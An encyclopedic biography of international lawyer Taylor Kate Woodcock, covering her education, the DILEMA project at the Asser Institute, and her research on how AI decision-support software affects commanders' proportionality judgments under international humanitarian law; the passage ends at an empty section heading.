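# Taylor Kate Woodcock, researcher on military AI and international law

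## Legal education and the route to the DILEMA project, up to September 2020

Taylor Kate Woodcock is an Australian international lawyer at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for research on international law in The Hague. She studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) when choosing targets, and is known for arguing that software can alter the law a commander applies even if it only advises the commander. In her doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), she asked how the technology shapes the legal judgments of the people using it, whereas lawyers typically ask whether the use of a new military technology is legal.

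Woodcock bases the argument on a view of international law as something people do. On this view, a vague word such as "excessive" gets its meaning partly from how commanders and their legal advisers apply it from one attack to the next, so software that influences their decisions can also influence what the word means. She gave an example in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an interview that followed her thesis defence on 25 March 2026. Commanders cannot foresee the particular errors of an opaque system, so attacks that rest on such errors may come to count as reasonable.

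### The law of a planned strike

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight in an armed conflict and protects those who take no part. Suppose a commander's intelligence staff report rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, and a family lives next door. The commander wants to bomb the warehouse.

The rule of distinction requires a commander to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and never to attack civilians or civilian objects directly. A warehouse is a lawful target if it holds rockets, but not if it holds only flour for the town's bakers, so the decision depends heavily on what the intelligence staff know about its contents. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists combatants, fighters, and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities as people whom a party may target directly.

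The duty of precautions then requires all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. The commander might send a drone for a second look, wait until the family has gone out, or pick a smaller bomb. The duty covers only feasible steps, so a unit without a drone does not break the law by failing to send one.

If the commander has done all this and the family may still die, the lawfulness of the attack depends on proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, alone or combined, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude in their study of customary law that state practice has made the same rule binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

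The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on what was expected before the bomb falls. A commander who expected ten deaths for a trivial gain has broken the rule even if the house turns out to be empty, and the death of an unforeseeable visitor does not make an attack disproportionate. "Concrete and direct" excludes vague hopes, such as shortening the war. The treaty gives no number for "excessive" and no formula for weighing military gain against lives. Some experienced military lawyers set the threshold at harm that shocks the conscience, others at harm that is unreasonable. In practice they ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

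The family's deaths can therefore be lawful. The ICRC, reporting on a meeting of experts, holds that incidental harm to civilians is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. Woodcock acknowledged in the University of Amsterdam interview that IHL "also tolerates a lot of harm".

### Two ways for software to enter the strike

Much of the software now in question depends on machine learning, which finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Engineers typically feed the program many labelled images, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until its guesses match the labels, without anyone writing down what a rocket store looks like. The program may end up with the wrong pattern. Woodcock's favoured example is a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs very successfully, but turned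 out to be relying on the snow behind the wolves. A program with the same fault might pick out the warehouse because of the lorries outside. A high accuracy rate would not expose the fault if the test images contained the same misleading cue, and Woodcock adds that such rates measure performance in tests, not in the mess of a war.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If the commander, instead of bombing the warehouse, sends such a weapon over the town to look for rocket launchers, it will strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore cannot determine beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where, which is the core objection in the ICRC's position paper (2026). The commander would have to judge distinction, precautions and proportionality in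 advance for a whole class of possible strikes.

A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations for a decision and does not itself use force. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) describes such systems that process large amounts of data to inform targeting decisions. Here the software might scan weeks of drone footage, mark the warehouse as a probable rocket store and estimate how many people sleep next door, but the commander still gives the order.

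Formally, the second case does not change the law. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC insisted that the duty to comply falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system, and that such tools must support human decisions rather than replace them. But the commander's knowledge of the warehouse may now come almost entirely from the software, and an officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is perhaps closer to the user of an autonomous weapon than the two definitions suggest. Woodcock's later work deals with these issues, but her first publication on military technology was about autonomous weapons.

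### Melbourne, Leiden and The Hague

Woodcock took a double degree in Law and International Studies, majoring in International Relations, at Deakin University in Melbourne. She then moved to the Netherlands for a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Leiden University, where she specialised in Public International Law and graduated cum laude in 2019.

According to the Asser Institute's *Taylor Woodcock joins the DILEMA Team* (2020), her Leiden thesis dealt with whether human rights treaties apply beyond a state's own borders, and in particular whether the right to life applies when states carry out targeted killings abroad. A human rights treaty typically binds a state towards people on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction. A state that kills a suspect by drone in another country may control neither the territory nor the person, and can argue that the treaty never protected the suspect.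 This matters because human rights law outside armed conflict allows deliberate killing only in very narrow circumstances, usually to save life from an imminent threat, whereas IHL lets a party attack an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment.

After Leiden she spent a year as an intern at the Asser Institute, in a research strand on human dignity and human security, where she worked on human rights law, IHL and international criminal law. She was also a pro bono research assistant for Human Rights in Practice, which conducts strategic litigation, using court cases to bring about change beyond the individual client. The internship probably mattered more to her joining the DILEMA project, since Berenice Boutin, the senior researcher who would lead it, belonged to the same strand.

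Dutch universities founded the Asser Institute in 1965 as a joint centre for international law. It is named after Tobias Asser, a Dutch jurist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1911, and covers public and private international law and European law. The institute is formally a separate foundation, but the University of Amsterdam appoints the five members of its supervisory board, employs its staff and seconds them to The Hague, according to the institute's *Mission and governance*. Woodcock could therefore do her research at the institute and take her doctorate at the university without changing employer.

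### War crimes, the social question and a year of wars

The publication list on her Asser Institute profile begins with *Lethal autonomous weapons, war crimes, and the Convention on Conventional Weapons*, a post of 28 May 2019 on The Global, a blog of the Global Governance Centre. She wrote it with Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute and at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies in Geneva. States had by then been discussing autonomous weapons for some years in a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for restricting or banning weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. Bo and Woodcock (2019) complained that the delegates had argued about definitions, the human role in the use of force and compliance with international humanitarian law, but had barely discussed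 criminal responsibility for war crimes.

They thought the silence was easy to explain. The Convention aims to prevent harm, so delegates ask in advance whether anyone could use a weapon lawfully, while criminal law applies after harm has occurred. States also could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, or whether any existed, and a dispute over prosecutions might have stopped the already slow negotiations. Disarmament treaties generally avoid the subject too. The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention individual criminal responsibility, and the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines leave each state to punish offenders under its own law.

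Against this, Bo and Woodcock argued that criminal law is the chief means of enforcing IHL, and that the prospect of prosecution deters violations and makes people take more care. They asserted this deterrent effect without demonstrating it. They also wrote that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and Additional Protocol I criminalise, "explicitly or implicitly", breaches of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The Rome Statute contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions, so its coverage of such failures is at most implicit.

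Their argument about the thresholds of guilt was stronger. If the autonomous weapon over the town mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher and destroys it, a prosecutor who wants to convict the commander must prove a guilty state of mind and a causal link between the commander's conduct and the deaths. But the commander only launched the weapon two hours earlier with a general target profile. Bo and Woodcock argued that existing degrees of automation already strained these tests, and that anyone who worked out what would satisfy them would also learn something about the human role in the use of force, which was on the delegates' agenda anyway. This argument holds even if states never agree to create new crimes.

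The group works by consensus, so one state can block a new treaty. The two lawyers wrote of the negotiation's "probable failure", but still valued it as a place where states and experts could exchange views. They have so far been right about the treaty. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention ended without a mandate for treaty negotiations, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Bo has continued to write about accountability. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who favours the use of autonomous weapons, Bo (2025) denied that mistakes in war must always leave an accountability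 gap, whether or not AI causes them.

Woodcock's next publication was *‘I Want to Put the Social Question Back on the Table’* (2019), an interview with Anne Orford, a professor at Melbourne Law School who was about to give the Asser Institute's annual lecture. Woodcock conducted it with her Asser colleagues Antoine Duval and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche. The interview concerned trade, investment and what Orford called the social question: how human life can escape the demands of the market. Woodcock asked how this related to Orford's forthcoming book on international law and the politics of history. Orford replied that the book had begun as the first chapter of another one and had grown because she had to explain why lawyers and historians use the past differently.

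Later in the interview, Orford remarked that "law is not a machine". She said that lawyers remake it each time they interpret it, and that routine hides the political choices they make in doing so. Woodcock later made a similar point about commanders. The interview shows that she knew this way of thinking about law before she began her doctoral research, though a single interview is weak evidence of influence.

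A third early work, *Year in Review 2019* (Roithmaier, Woodcock and Dima, 2021), surveyed that year's main events and legal developments in IHL for the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. The hundred-page chapter came out after Woodcock had started her doctorate. Terry Gill, a specialist in military law at the University of Amsterdam, was one of the Yearbook's editors and one of the applicants for the grant that would pay for her research.

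### Boutin's grant

On 27 November 2019, the day the Orford interview appeared, the Asser Institute's *NWO Grant awarded to the DILEMA Project* (2019) announced that Boutin had won €615,000 from the Dutch Research Council (NWO). Gill had supported the application, as had Tom van Engers, an Amsterdam professor who works on law and computing and who also held a position at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. The project was first called "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies" and later renamed Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence, or DILEMA. Another Asser Institute announcement listed Bo and Woodcock's post first in its further reading, nine months before Woodcock joined the project.

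Boutin's team set out to ensure that military AI would support soldiers' critical judgment and never replace it. They planned to study why people must keep control over military technology, where human involvement matters most for compliance and accountability, and how designers can use technical means to build in such limits. They also planned to test and refine their proposals in policy simulations.

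The project covered more than autonomous weapons from the start. The Amsterdam Center for International Law's *Responsible use of AI technologies in the military context* (2019) pointed to reconnaissance, intelligence gathering, and identifying and ranking targets, tasks in which software can affect a decision long before anyone fires. Woodcock gave a practical reason for this scope some years later, in the Asser Institute's *Interview PhD researcher Taylor Woodcock*. She said that armed forces can adopt such software far more easily than autonomous weapons, and with much less scrutiny than it deserves.

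The plan was to examine why human control must be guaranteed, which presumes that it must be, and to find the conditions under which armed forces could benefit from AI within the law, which presumes that such conditions exist for many uses. The funding may have encouraged the second assumption, since NWO ran the grant programme with the city of The Hague and four ministries, including the Ministry of Defence (Amsterdam Law School, 2019).

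The project's partners had different aims. Besides TNO, they included Thales Nederland, the Dutch arm of a large defence company, and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons. The other original partners were the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, and the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Bo's institution. By the time work began, the Asser Institute's *DILEMA research project on military AI formally started* also listed the Ministry of Defence, NATO's Office of Legal Affairs and an international society for military law.

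DILEMA started in September 2020 with a planned term of four years. Woodcock joined on 1 September as a doctoral researcher, alongside the junior researcher Klaudia Klonowska. Gill and van Engers supervised the project. The Asser Institute described her subject at the time as the obligations that apply to military uses of AI under IHL and human rights law. This was still a fairly conventional question about which rules apply, and it did not yet include how commanders reason.

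## First years on the project and joint work, 2020 to 2023

Woodcock began her work for DILEMA in the winter of 2020–21 with *Artificial intelligence: Is the answer more law?*, a post for the Asser Institute replying to a lecture by the legal scholar Andrew Murray. Murray had spoken at the institute on 26 November 2020 about law and human agency in the time of AI. Van den Meerssche (2020) had interviewed him before the lecture in *The Time has Come for International Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*. Murray wanted an international institution to set new standards for AI.

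Murray argued that algorithms take agency away from the people who use them, who see only what the algorithm selects, and from the people they assess, who become data points. Woodcock accepted most of this, but thought Murray had turned to new law before anyone had established how much human agency existing law presupposes. If IHL already requires a commander to make a free and informed decision, a commander who relies on software that erodes that decision may already be in breach. If only the result of the attack matters, there may be a gap for new law to fill. She left the question open and admitted that the post raised more questions than it set out to answer.

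She adopted Murray's definition of agency, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz and requires capacity, available choices and freedom from interference. This definition fits armies poorly. Intelligence officers have always decided what information commanders receive, so freedom from interference alone is not enough to distinguish a misleading algorithm from an officer who passes on information selectively. In a later interview with the Asser Institute, she instead discussed how people exercise agency within the practice of law.

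Her next post appeared on the blog Human Rights Here in July 2021. According to the Asser Institute's *Eclipsing Human Rights* (2021), a synopsis of the post, she complained that the debate on military AI concentrated on IHL and neglected human rights law, especially procedural duties such as the duty to investigate. If a strike on a suspected rocket store kills the family next door and the building held no rockets, an investigator will want to know why the software marked it, but an opaque model may provide only a score. Woodcock suggested that this opacity could keep states from carrying out the effective investigations that both bodies of law require.

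Even when a model is opaque, an investigator can still ask who tested the software, on which images, and whether anyone sent a drone for a second look. But such records exist only if somebody decided before the strike to keep them. This supports Woodcock's further argument that states should pay more attention to the stages before deployment and to the companies that build the software. For the companies, she relied on the business and human rights framework. Its central text, the UN Guiding Principles, creates no new legal obligations, so a state that does not want to regulate its defence industry can ignore much of it. The problem from her Leiden thesis also applies here, because a human rights treaty that does not cover a strike abroad creates no duty to investigate it.

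Others have since worked on the neglected subject. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) applied human rights law to autonomous weapons, on the ground that this law covers policing as well as war. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) analysed how the two bodies of law intersect on autonomous weapons, then asked how far the argument extends to other military AI.

### Proportionality as a calculation

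In January 2022 Woodcock published a working paper with three DILEMA colleagues: van Engers, the international lawyer Magdalena Pacholska, and Tomasz Zurek, a computer scientist who models legal reasoning. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) proposed a model, for use in decision-support systems, that compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage. They had presented it the month before at a workshop on AI and law (Asser Institute, *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL*, 2022).

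Harm and advantage have no common unit, so a program must first turn both into numbers. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a mechanism for this that Zurek and co-authors introduced in 2022. The mechanism treats military advantage and civilian welfare as two general "values", each made up of more specific ones. Military advantage depends on factors such as the ground an attack gains and how far it disrupts the enemy's activity. Civilian welfare covers life, health, possessions and infrastructure. The program takes a score for how far an attack would satisfy each specific value, and combines the scores into one number for military advantage and one for civilian welfare. The 2023 model uses expected scores, because the law judges an attack on what the commander expected.

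The comparison itself appears in its simplest form in a related paper, on which Woodcock did not work. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write IH for incidental harm, MA for military advantage and p for the threshold of excessiveness. The program labels an attack legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

and illegal otherwise. Suppose that a large bomb on the warehouse scores 10 for advantage and 4 for harm, while a small bomb scores 4 and 2. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.5. If p is 0.6, both attacks are legal. If p is 0.45, only the large bomb is, and if p is 0.3, neither is. Lawyers who disagree about the word "excessive" would disagree about p instead, and about the scales as well: a programmer who doubles every score for advantage halves every ratio, though nothing in the town has changed.

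Kwik and colleagues add a formula for the duty to minimise harm. It selects the attack with the lowest ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, which in the example is the large bomb, even though it does twice the harm of the small one. The law sometimes permits this choice, since a commander need not give up too much military advantage to spare civilians, but the formula treats it as required. Under the law, the commander may also choose the small bomb, and may have to if it would achieve the attack's aim.

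The modellers recognise some of these difficulties. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers write that any commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, but it is much less clear whether destroying a museum with all its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Reasonable commanders may decide such a case differently, and the law accepts any judgment that is not unreasonable. The modellers suggest that one might infer the weights from many past cases. Those weights would reflect how commanders have weighed lives, including commanders who weighed them badly.

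The January 2022 working paper identified explainability and the "reasonable commander" standard as issues for its own model. The two are closely connected, because a commander who must justify a strike needs reasons, and "the ratio was 0.4" is a reason only if somebody can defend the scores behind it. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers later proposed writing the legal tests as explicit rules, which people can inspect, and leaving less transparent techniques to other parts of the system. The numbers that go into those rules may still come from a model that people cannot inspect. In their design, a commander can use the proportionality module as an adviser or hand the test over to an autonomous device, so much the same code could serve in both decision support and autonomous weapons.

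Woodcock moved away from this approach. She told the Asser Institute in the later interview that commanders cannot base such judgments on calculations fixed in advance, and in her 2023 article she rejected software that recommends proportionality verdicts. A 2025 policy note from HCSS, one of DILEMA's original partners, also warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to numerical computation.

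### What meaningful human control is for

In May 2022 the Asser Institute (2022) announced the paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers together with a chapter by Boutin and Woodcock, *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*. The chapter was online that month and came out two years later in a research handbook on warfare and AI. Boutin and Woodcock (2024) also wanted to build law into the design of military AI, but they focused on the people who would use the technology.

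Meaningful human control is the contested idea that people must keep a sufficient kind of control over military AI and the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 called for such control "over individual attacks", while others used the phrase differently. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, supported the idea but listed basic questions it left open, including whether the control applies to the technology or to the wider situation of its use, and how much of it engineers can program into a machine. In the case of the autonomous weapon over the town, an operator with an abort button controls the weapon but may know nothing about the street below. A commander who confines the weapon to an empty industrial estate controls the situation, even with no way to stop the weapon.

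Boutin and Woodcock found the notion of meaningful human control too indeterminate to put into practice, and thought it had to cover military AI in general to support existing law. They therefore examined its purpose and related it to human agency and responsibility. Woodcock explained this connection on the podcast On AiR in October 2022. According to the Asser Institute's summary (2022), she described meaningful human control as an intuition that a human element should remain in warfare, and added that AI can alter the agency of the people who interact with it and make it harder to ascribe responsibility in international law.

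This is a better starting point for decision support than control alone. No bomb falls on the warehouse without the commander's order, so in one sense the commander has full control. But if the commander cannot tell whether the software is right, the order reflects little of the commander's own judgment, and it is unclear how much blame the commander deserves for a mistake.

They proposed legal "compliance by design", with more emphasis on the stages before deployment. For the warehouse software, developers and military lawyers might have to settle in advance which images count as examples of a rocket store, how the screen shows uncertainty, and what the commander learns about the people next door. An article on the website Just Security gives similar examples. A poorly designed interface may overload operators or push them towards one outcome, and if legal advisers are not involved from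 the beginning, technical choices in effect decide important questions of IHL.

Design can help a commander judge whether an attack is proportionate, but the commander still has to make the judgment. Developers work long before an attack and do not know, for example, how many people will be asleep in the targeted house. Boutin and Woodcock's approach is therefore more modest, and probably more workable, than a program that applies the proportionality rule itself.

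In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, dealt with the indeterminacy differently. Kwik looked for what proposals had in common across official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021, and developed a framework of five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. A commander who understands the weapon and its surroundings can choose a suitable weapon and way of using it (weaponeering) and restrict the circumstances in which it operates (context control). Awareness and these restrictions make the weapon's behaviour more predictable, and a commander who could predict what it would do can more fairly be held accountable for it.

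The framework gives a commander something to check before launching the weapon over the town. Kwik also uses it to identify ways in which awareness fails, such as ignorance of the system, too much trust in it, and too little knowledge of the surroundings. These failures are just as likely with software that only advises. Weaponeering and context control apply less well to such software, because they assume there is a weapon to choose and a space in which to confine it. Existing proposals may also agree on too little to form the basis of a standard. Boutin and Woodcock's question about purpose is harder to answer, but it does not depend on that agreement.

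### Software first, or a treaty first

Woodcock brought the same concern with software to a wider audience in the podcast and the interview, where she complained that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had drawn attention away from it. She called the prohibition of autonomous weapons an important issue for states, but told the Asser Institute that other issues might prove more urgent. She pointed out that armed forces can link several programs, so that one algorithm feeds into another. If one program identifies the warehouse and another ranks it among the day's targets, the commander may see only the ranking, and so take a wrong guess about the lorries outside as fact.

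When the interviewer asked whether AI in warfare needed more law, Woodcock said, much as she had told Murray, that lawyers should first clarify how existing law regulates the technology. She suggested guidance modelled on the Tallinn Manual, in which a group of experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations.

Human Rights Watch (2021) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had already called for a treaty that would preserve meaningful human control over the use of force and ban autonomous weapons that target people. States had been discussing such weapons since 2013, and Human Rights Watch saw the December 2021 review conference as the time to decide whether to negotiate under the Convention or elsewhere. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the talks have still not produced one.

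A treaty binds the states that join it, whereas governments can choose whether to follow an experts' manual. Woodcock did not deny this serious advantage, but she objected to the sequence and scope of the work. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the warehouse software, since a commander still gives the order.

Some campaigners now want restrictions on software too. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* calls for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, such as decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards are in place. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the protection of civilians may gradually weaken as armed forces accept limited human judgment and replace qualitative judgments with probabilities. It recommends that states explain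 in their military doctrine how they will maintain the standard of protection, and develop common good practices. These recommendations are fairly close to the guidance Woodcock had in mind.

The possibility that the law will drift is a problem for anyone who wants to clarify it first, especially Woodcock. If "excessive" gets its meaning partly from what commanders do, the law may change while experts are still describing it. A manual published after ten years of software-assisted strikes could record a lower standard as the existing one. Her proposal therefore depends on the guidance coming early. A moratorium would allow more time, but the armed forces that already use such software would have to agree to it, and the Geneva talks give little reason to expect that they will.

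### Reviewing software before its use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine, before deploying it, whether international law would prohibit its use. In 2023, Woodcock and Klonowska, by then a doctoral candidate working on decision-support systems, discussed this duty in "Legal Review of AWS", an episode of the University of Queensland podcast *Law and the Future of War*. They spoke about what the duty means for decision-support systems and the technical challenges of carrying out a review during design and development.

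The duty does not obviously cover such systems, since the warehouse software destroys nothing and a state might classify it with its office equipment. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a researcher in Frankfurt, cites Klonowska's work for the view that the duty arguably does cover them. In her abstract on large language models in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), she separates models with direct implications for targeting from those with indirect implications or none. That distinction seems sensible, because a program that marks warehouses for bombing would need a review but one that orders spare parts would not.

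The review is harder for software than for a missile. Reviewers assess a weapon for particular tasks and circumstances, as Kwik and colleagues note. Many states condemned Iraq for firing inaccurate Scud missiles at Israeli population centres in the Gulf War, yet a missile of that kind might pass a review if it was intended only for places without civilians. Software is much easier to move between settings. An army might take a program that passed its review for finding launchers in a desert and use it over a town the next day, and a developer who retrains it on new images creates a program the reviewer never examined. A state that took the duty seriously would have to repeat the review after every substantial change. Article 36 also binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

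On 11 October 2023 Woodcock and Bo held a workshop in The Hague on distinction and discrimination in military uses of AI, which the University of Amsterdam lists among Woodcock's activities. A program that has learned to treat young men from a certain district as fighters discriminates in the everyday sense, and it also fails to distinguish civilians from fighters whenever one of those men is a civilian.

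The DILEMA conference took place over the following two days. In the opening keynote, Noam Lubell of the University of Essex asked whether human judgment is a legal requirement in critical decisions, a question close to the one Woodcock had put to Murray. According to the Asser Institute, the organisers by then also included the philosopher of technology Sadjad Soltanzadeh and Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law. Woodcock chaired a panel on how military AI affects discourses and doctrines. Marijn Hoijtink of the University of Antwerp spoke on the panel about the rise of platform corporations in warfare, two years after Woodcock had urged states to look harder at the companies behind military AI.

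## The 2023 article on proportionality and decision-support software

*Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2023) examines whether commanders who work with machine learning can still make the judgment that proportionality requires. Woodcock submitted the article to *Global Society* in November 2022. It went online a year later and appeared in the January 2024 issue.

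### Rules, standards and legal reasoning

Woodcock treats international law as a set of social practices, one of which is legal reasoning. In this practice, someone applies a norm to facts and makes a claim, which others accept or reject according to shared ideas of what counts as a valid legal argument. Judges do this after an attack, and a commander deciding whether to bomb the warehouse does it beforehand with a legal adviser and the staff who supply the facts. Woodcock uses "human agency" here to mean the part people play in such a practice. Unlike the definition she had borrowed from Murray, this one covers a whole staff, and software can change how the staff reasons even if nobody feels any interference.

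She then distinguishes rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, since anyone with a reliable measurement can tell whether a driver broke it, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard, because someone has to judge what care the road and the weather called for. Woodcock argues that proportionality works like a standard, though lawyers often call it a "rule", because "excessive" has no fixed measure and depends on the circumstances of the attack. She cites the legal scholar David Kennedy for the view that broad standards both encourage and require professional judgment. On her reading, IHL limits civilian harm partly by requiring a certain quality of decision-making, not just a correct result.

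Much of the article depends on this last step, which is open to question. States may settle on a vague word because they cannot agree on a precise one, in which case the word is weak evidence of how a commander must reason. Woodcock's better evidence is how lawyers and armies have since applied the word.

The article divides decision-support systems (DSS) into two kinds. "Recommendation DSS" would assess for the commander whether a proposed attack is proportionate. "Information DSS" would supply facts for that judgment, such as the number of people in a house next to the target. Armed forces already used programs that estimate collateral damage, but Woodcock treated recommendation DSS as hypothetical. In a footnote she assumed, "without conceding", that engineers could build it. She therefore argued that commanders should not rely on such a system even if it works as intended.

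### Software that recommends a verdict

Woodcock argues that machine learning removes the context on which proportionality depends. A model trained on a thousand past strikes that officers had labelled proportionate or excessive would rate the attack on the warehouse by its likeness to those strikes. But the attack may be worth more than usual because these are the enemy's last rockets in the district, or it may cut the power to a hospital. People who know the aims and course of the war can tell which of these facts matter and why, while the model has only correlations, some of which may be irrelevant. Woodcock adds that more data would not solve the problem, because the commander also needs background knowledge of the conflict and the armed forces involved.

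This objection is strong against a classifier of that kind, but it is now dated. Woodcock opens the article with ChatGPT, yet her account of machine learning's limits relies heavily on a 2018 critique of deep learning by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. A current language model can read the intelligence reports on a particular warehouse and list the facts for and against the strike. It may still omit something that nobody wrote down, and the argument it gives may not be what produced its verdict. *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), the Asser Institute's summary of the article, reports that she concludes such systems "currently lack the capacity" for these judgments. That wording makes the conclusion depend on the state of the technology. Woodcock's closing remarks also refer to the current state of the art, but her other two reasons would apply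 even to much better software.

Proportionality is a qualitative judgment. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so lawyers ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. This imagined commander has the experience, training and understanding of military operations that real commanders ordinarily have, and makes reasonable use of the available information. A real commander who sincerely believed an attack was proportionate can still fail the test. A committee used it in 2000 when it reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal.

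Woodcock calls the standard "intersubjective". Commanders learn what is reasonable from their training, their colleagues and the culture of their armed forces, and their decisions in turn shape what "reasonable" means. She concludes that no one can compute reasonableness from outside, because judging it takes a person who belongs to that community and understands what an attack does to people.

The same account could be used against her. If practice determines what is reasonable, a good record of practice is evidence of what is reasonable, and a model trained on that record might predict fairly well what most commanders would decide. Woodcock could answer that a prediction gives the commander no reason for the attack. She could also answer that commanders may share bad habits, but she would need a standard that does not come from practice alone to call those habits bad.

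Her remaining reason provides such a measure. Deciding whether deaths are excessive requires valuing human life, and Woodcock argues that people can do this because they are themselves sentient and mortal. She supports this with the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and protects people not covered by any treaty through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice was unwilling to declare nuclear weapons illegal based on the clause alone. Woodcock uses it more cautiously, as a guide to interpreting proportionality.

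She also quotes Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, who wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality". Heyns was discussing robots that kill without a human decision. When software advises, a mortal commander still makes the decision. A printed casualty table does not value life either, and nobody calls it unfit for that reason. The objection therefore holds only if commanders in practice let the software's recommendation replace their own weighing of lives, and the article contains no experiment, interviews or case study that could show whether they do.

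Some evidence may come from within the DILEMA project. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners to examine attempts to encode the legal notion of reasonableness and to raise users' trust with confidence scores. These attempts make the system Woodcock described less hypothetical than it was in 2023.

### Software that supplies information

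Woodcock is less categorical about systems that only inform decisions. She accepts that commanders may use them, but warns that their unreliability, bias and opacity can shape a legal judgment before anyone consciously makes it.

Models work best on cases that resemble their training data, and war regularly produces cases that do not. An army would have to collect and label huge amounts of material to cover even the foreseeable cases. Enemies can also deliberately cause a model to make errors. Woodcock mentions an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle. Bo and two co-authors had pointed out earlier that year that IHL sets no maximum failure rate. Woodcock can therefore call unreliable software dangerous but cannot say at what error rate a commander must stop using it.

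Bias can come from past human decisions, from the people who label the data, and from the way a model compresses the data, which may amplify the other two. Users add their own biases. They may trust the software too much, look only for information that confirms its output, or lose skills they no longer practise. Woodcock argues that a commander may therefore not realise that the output needs checking.

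Opacity matters because proportionality obliges commanders to collect and consider the information reasonably available to them. A commander who cannot find out why the software reported a house as empty does not know how much weight the report deserves. Woodcock writes that commanders need at least a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced a specific output, and a justification of how they used that output, though she does not ask for a complete technical explanation. Courts and military investigators would need a justification too.

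Woodcock also writes that data-driven algorithms make predictions "without the possibility of explanation". If both this claim and her minimum are right, no such system can meet the second requirement, and commanders should not use one to assess proportionality at all. She does not draw this conclusion. She may mean a looser kind of explanation, such as a list of the features that most influenced a result, but she does not specify how much explanation would be enough.

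Her main example is a system that reports whether civilians are present in an area. It affects the proportionality assessment by estimating both how many people are there and which of them count towards the expected civilian harm. Fighters and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities are excluded.

Woodcock connects this with "signature" targeting, in which armed forces select people because their behaviour fits a suspicious pattern. They might, for example, target men of a certain age who carry arms in a particular area but have no other link to the fighting. She considers the practice legally dubious even without AI. If records of such strikes enter the training data, the model may learn the pattern or a proxy for it, and nobody may be able to tell.

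Suppose six civilians are near the warehouse, and the software wrongly marks four of them, all young men, as fighters. The expected civilian harm falls from six deaths to two. The commander may also count the four men's deaths as a military gain, so one mistake alters both sides of the comparison. The commander could then reason correctly about proportionality and still approve an attack they would have had to reject if the count had been right.

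The example also makes the two kinds of software harder to distinguish. Woodcock concludes from it that selecting information is itself a contextual and social judgment that machine learning cannot make. But she called recommendation systems unfit partly because their task requires contextual judgment. By the same reasoning, a system that decides who counts as a civilian should also be unfit, and her milder conclusion would hold only for simpler tasks, such as counting the people in a house.

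### Could anyone program proportionality?

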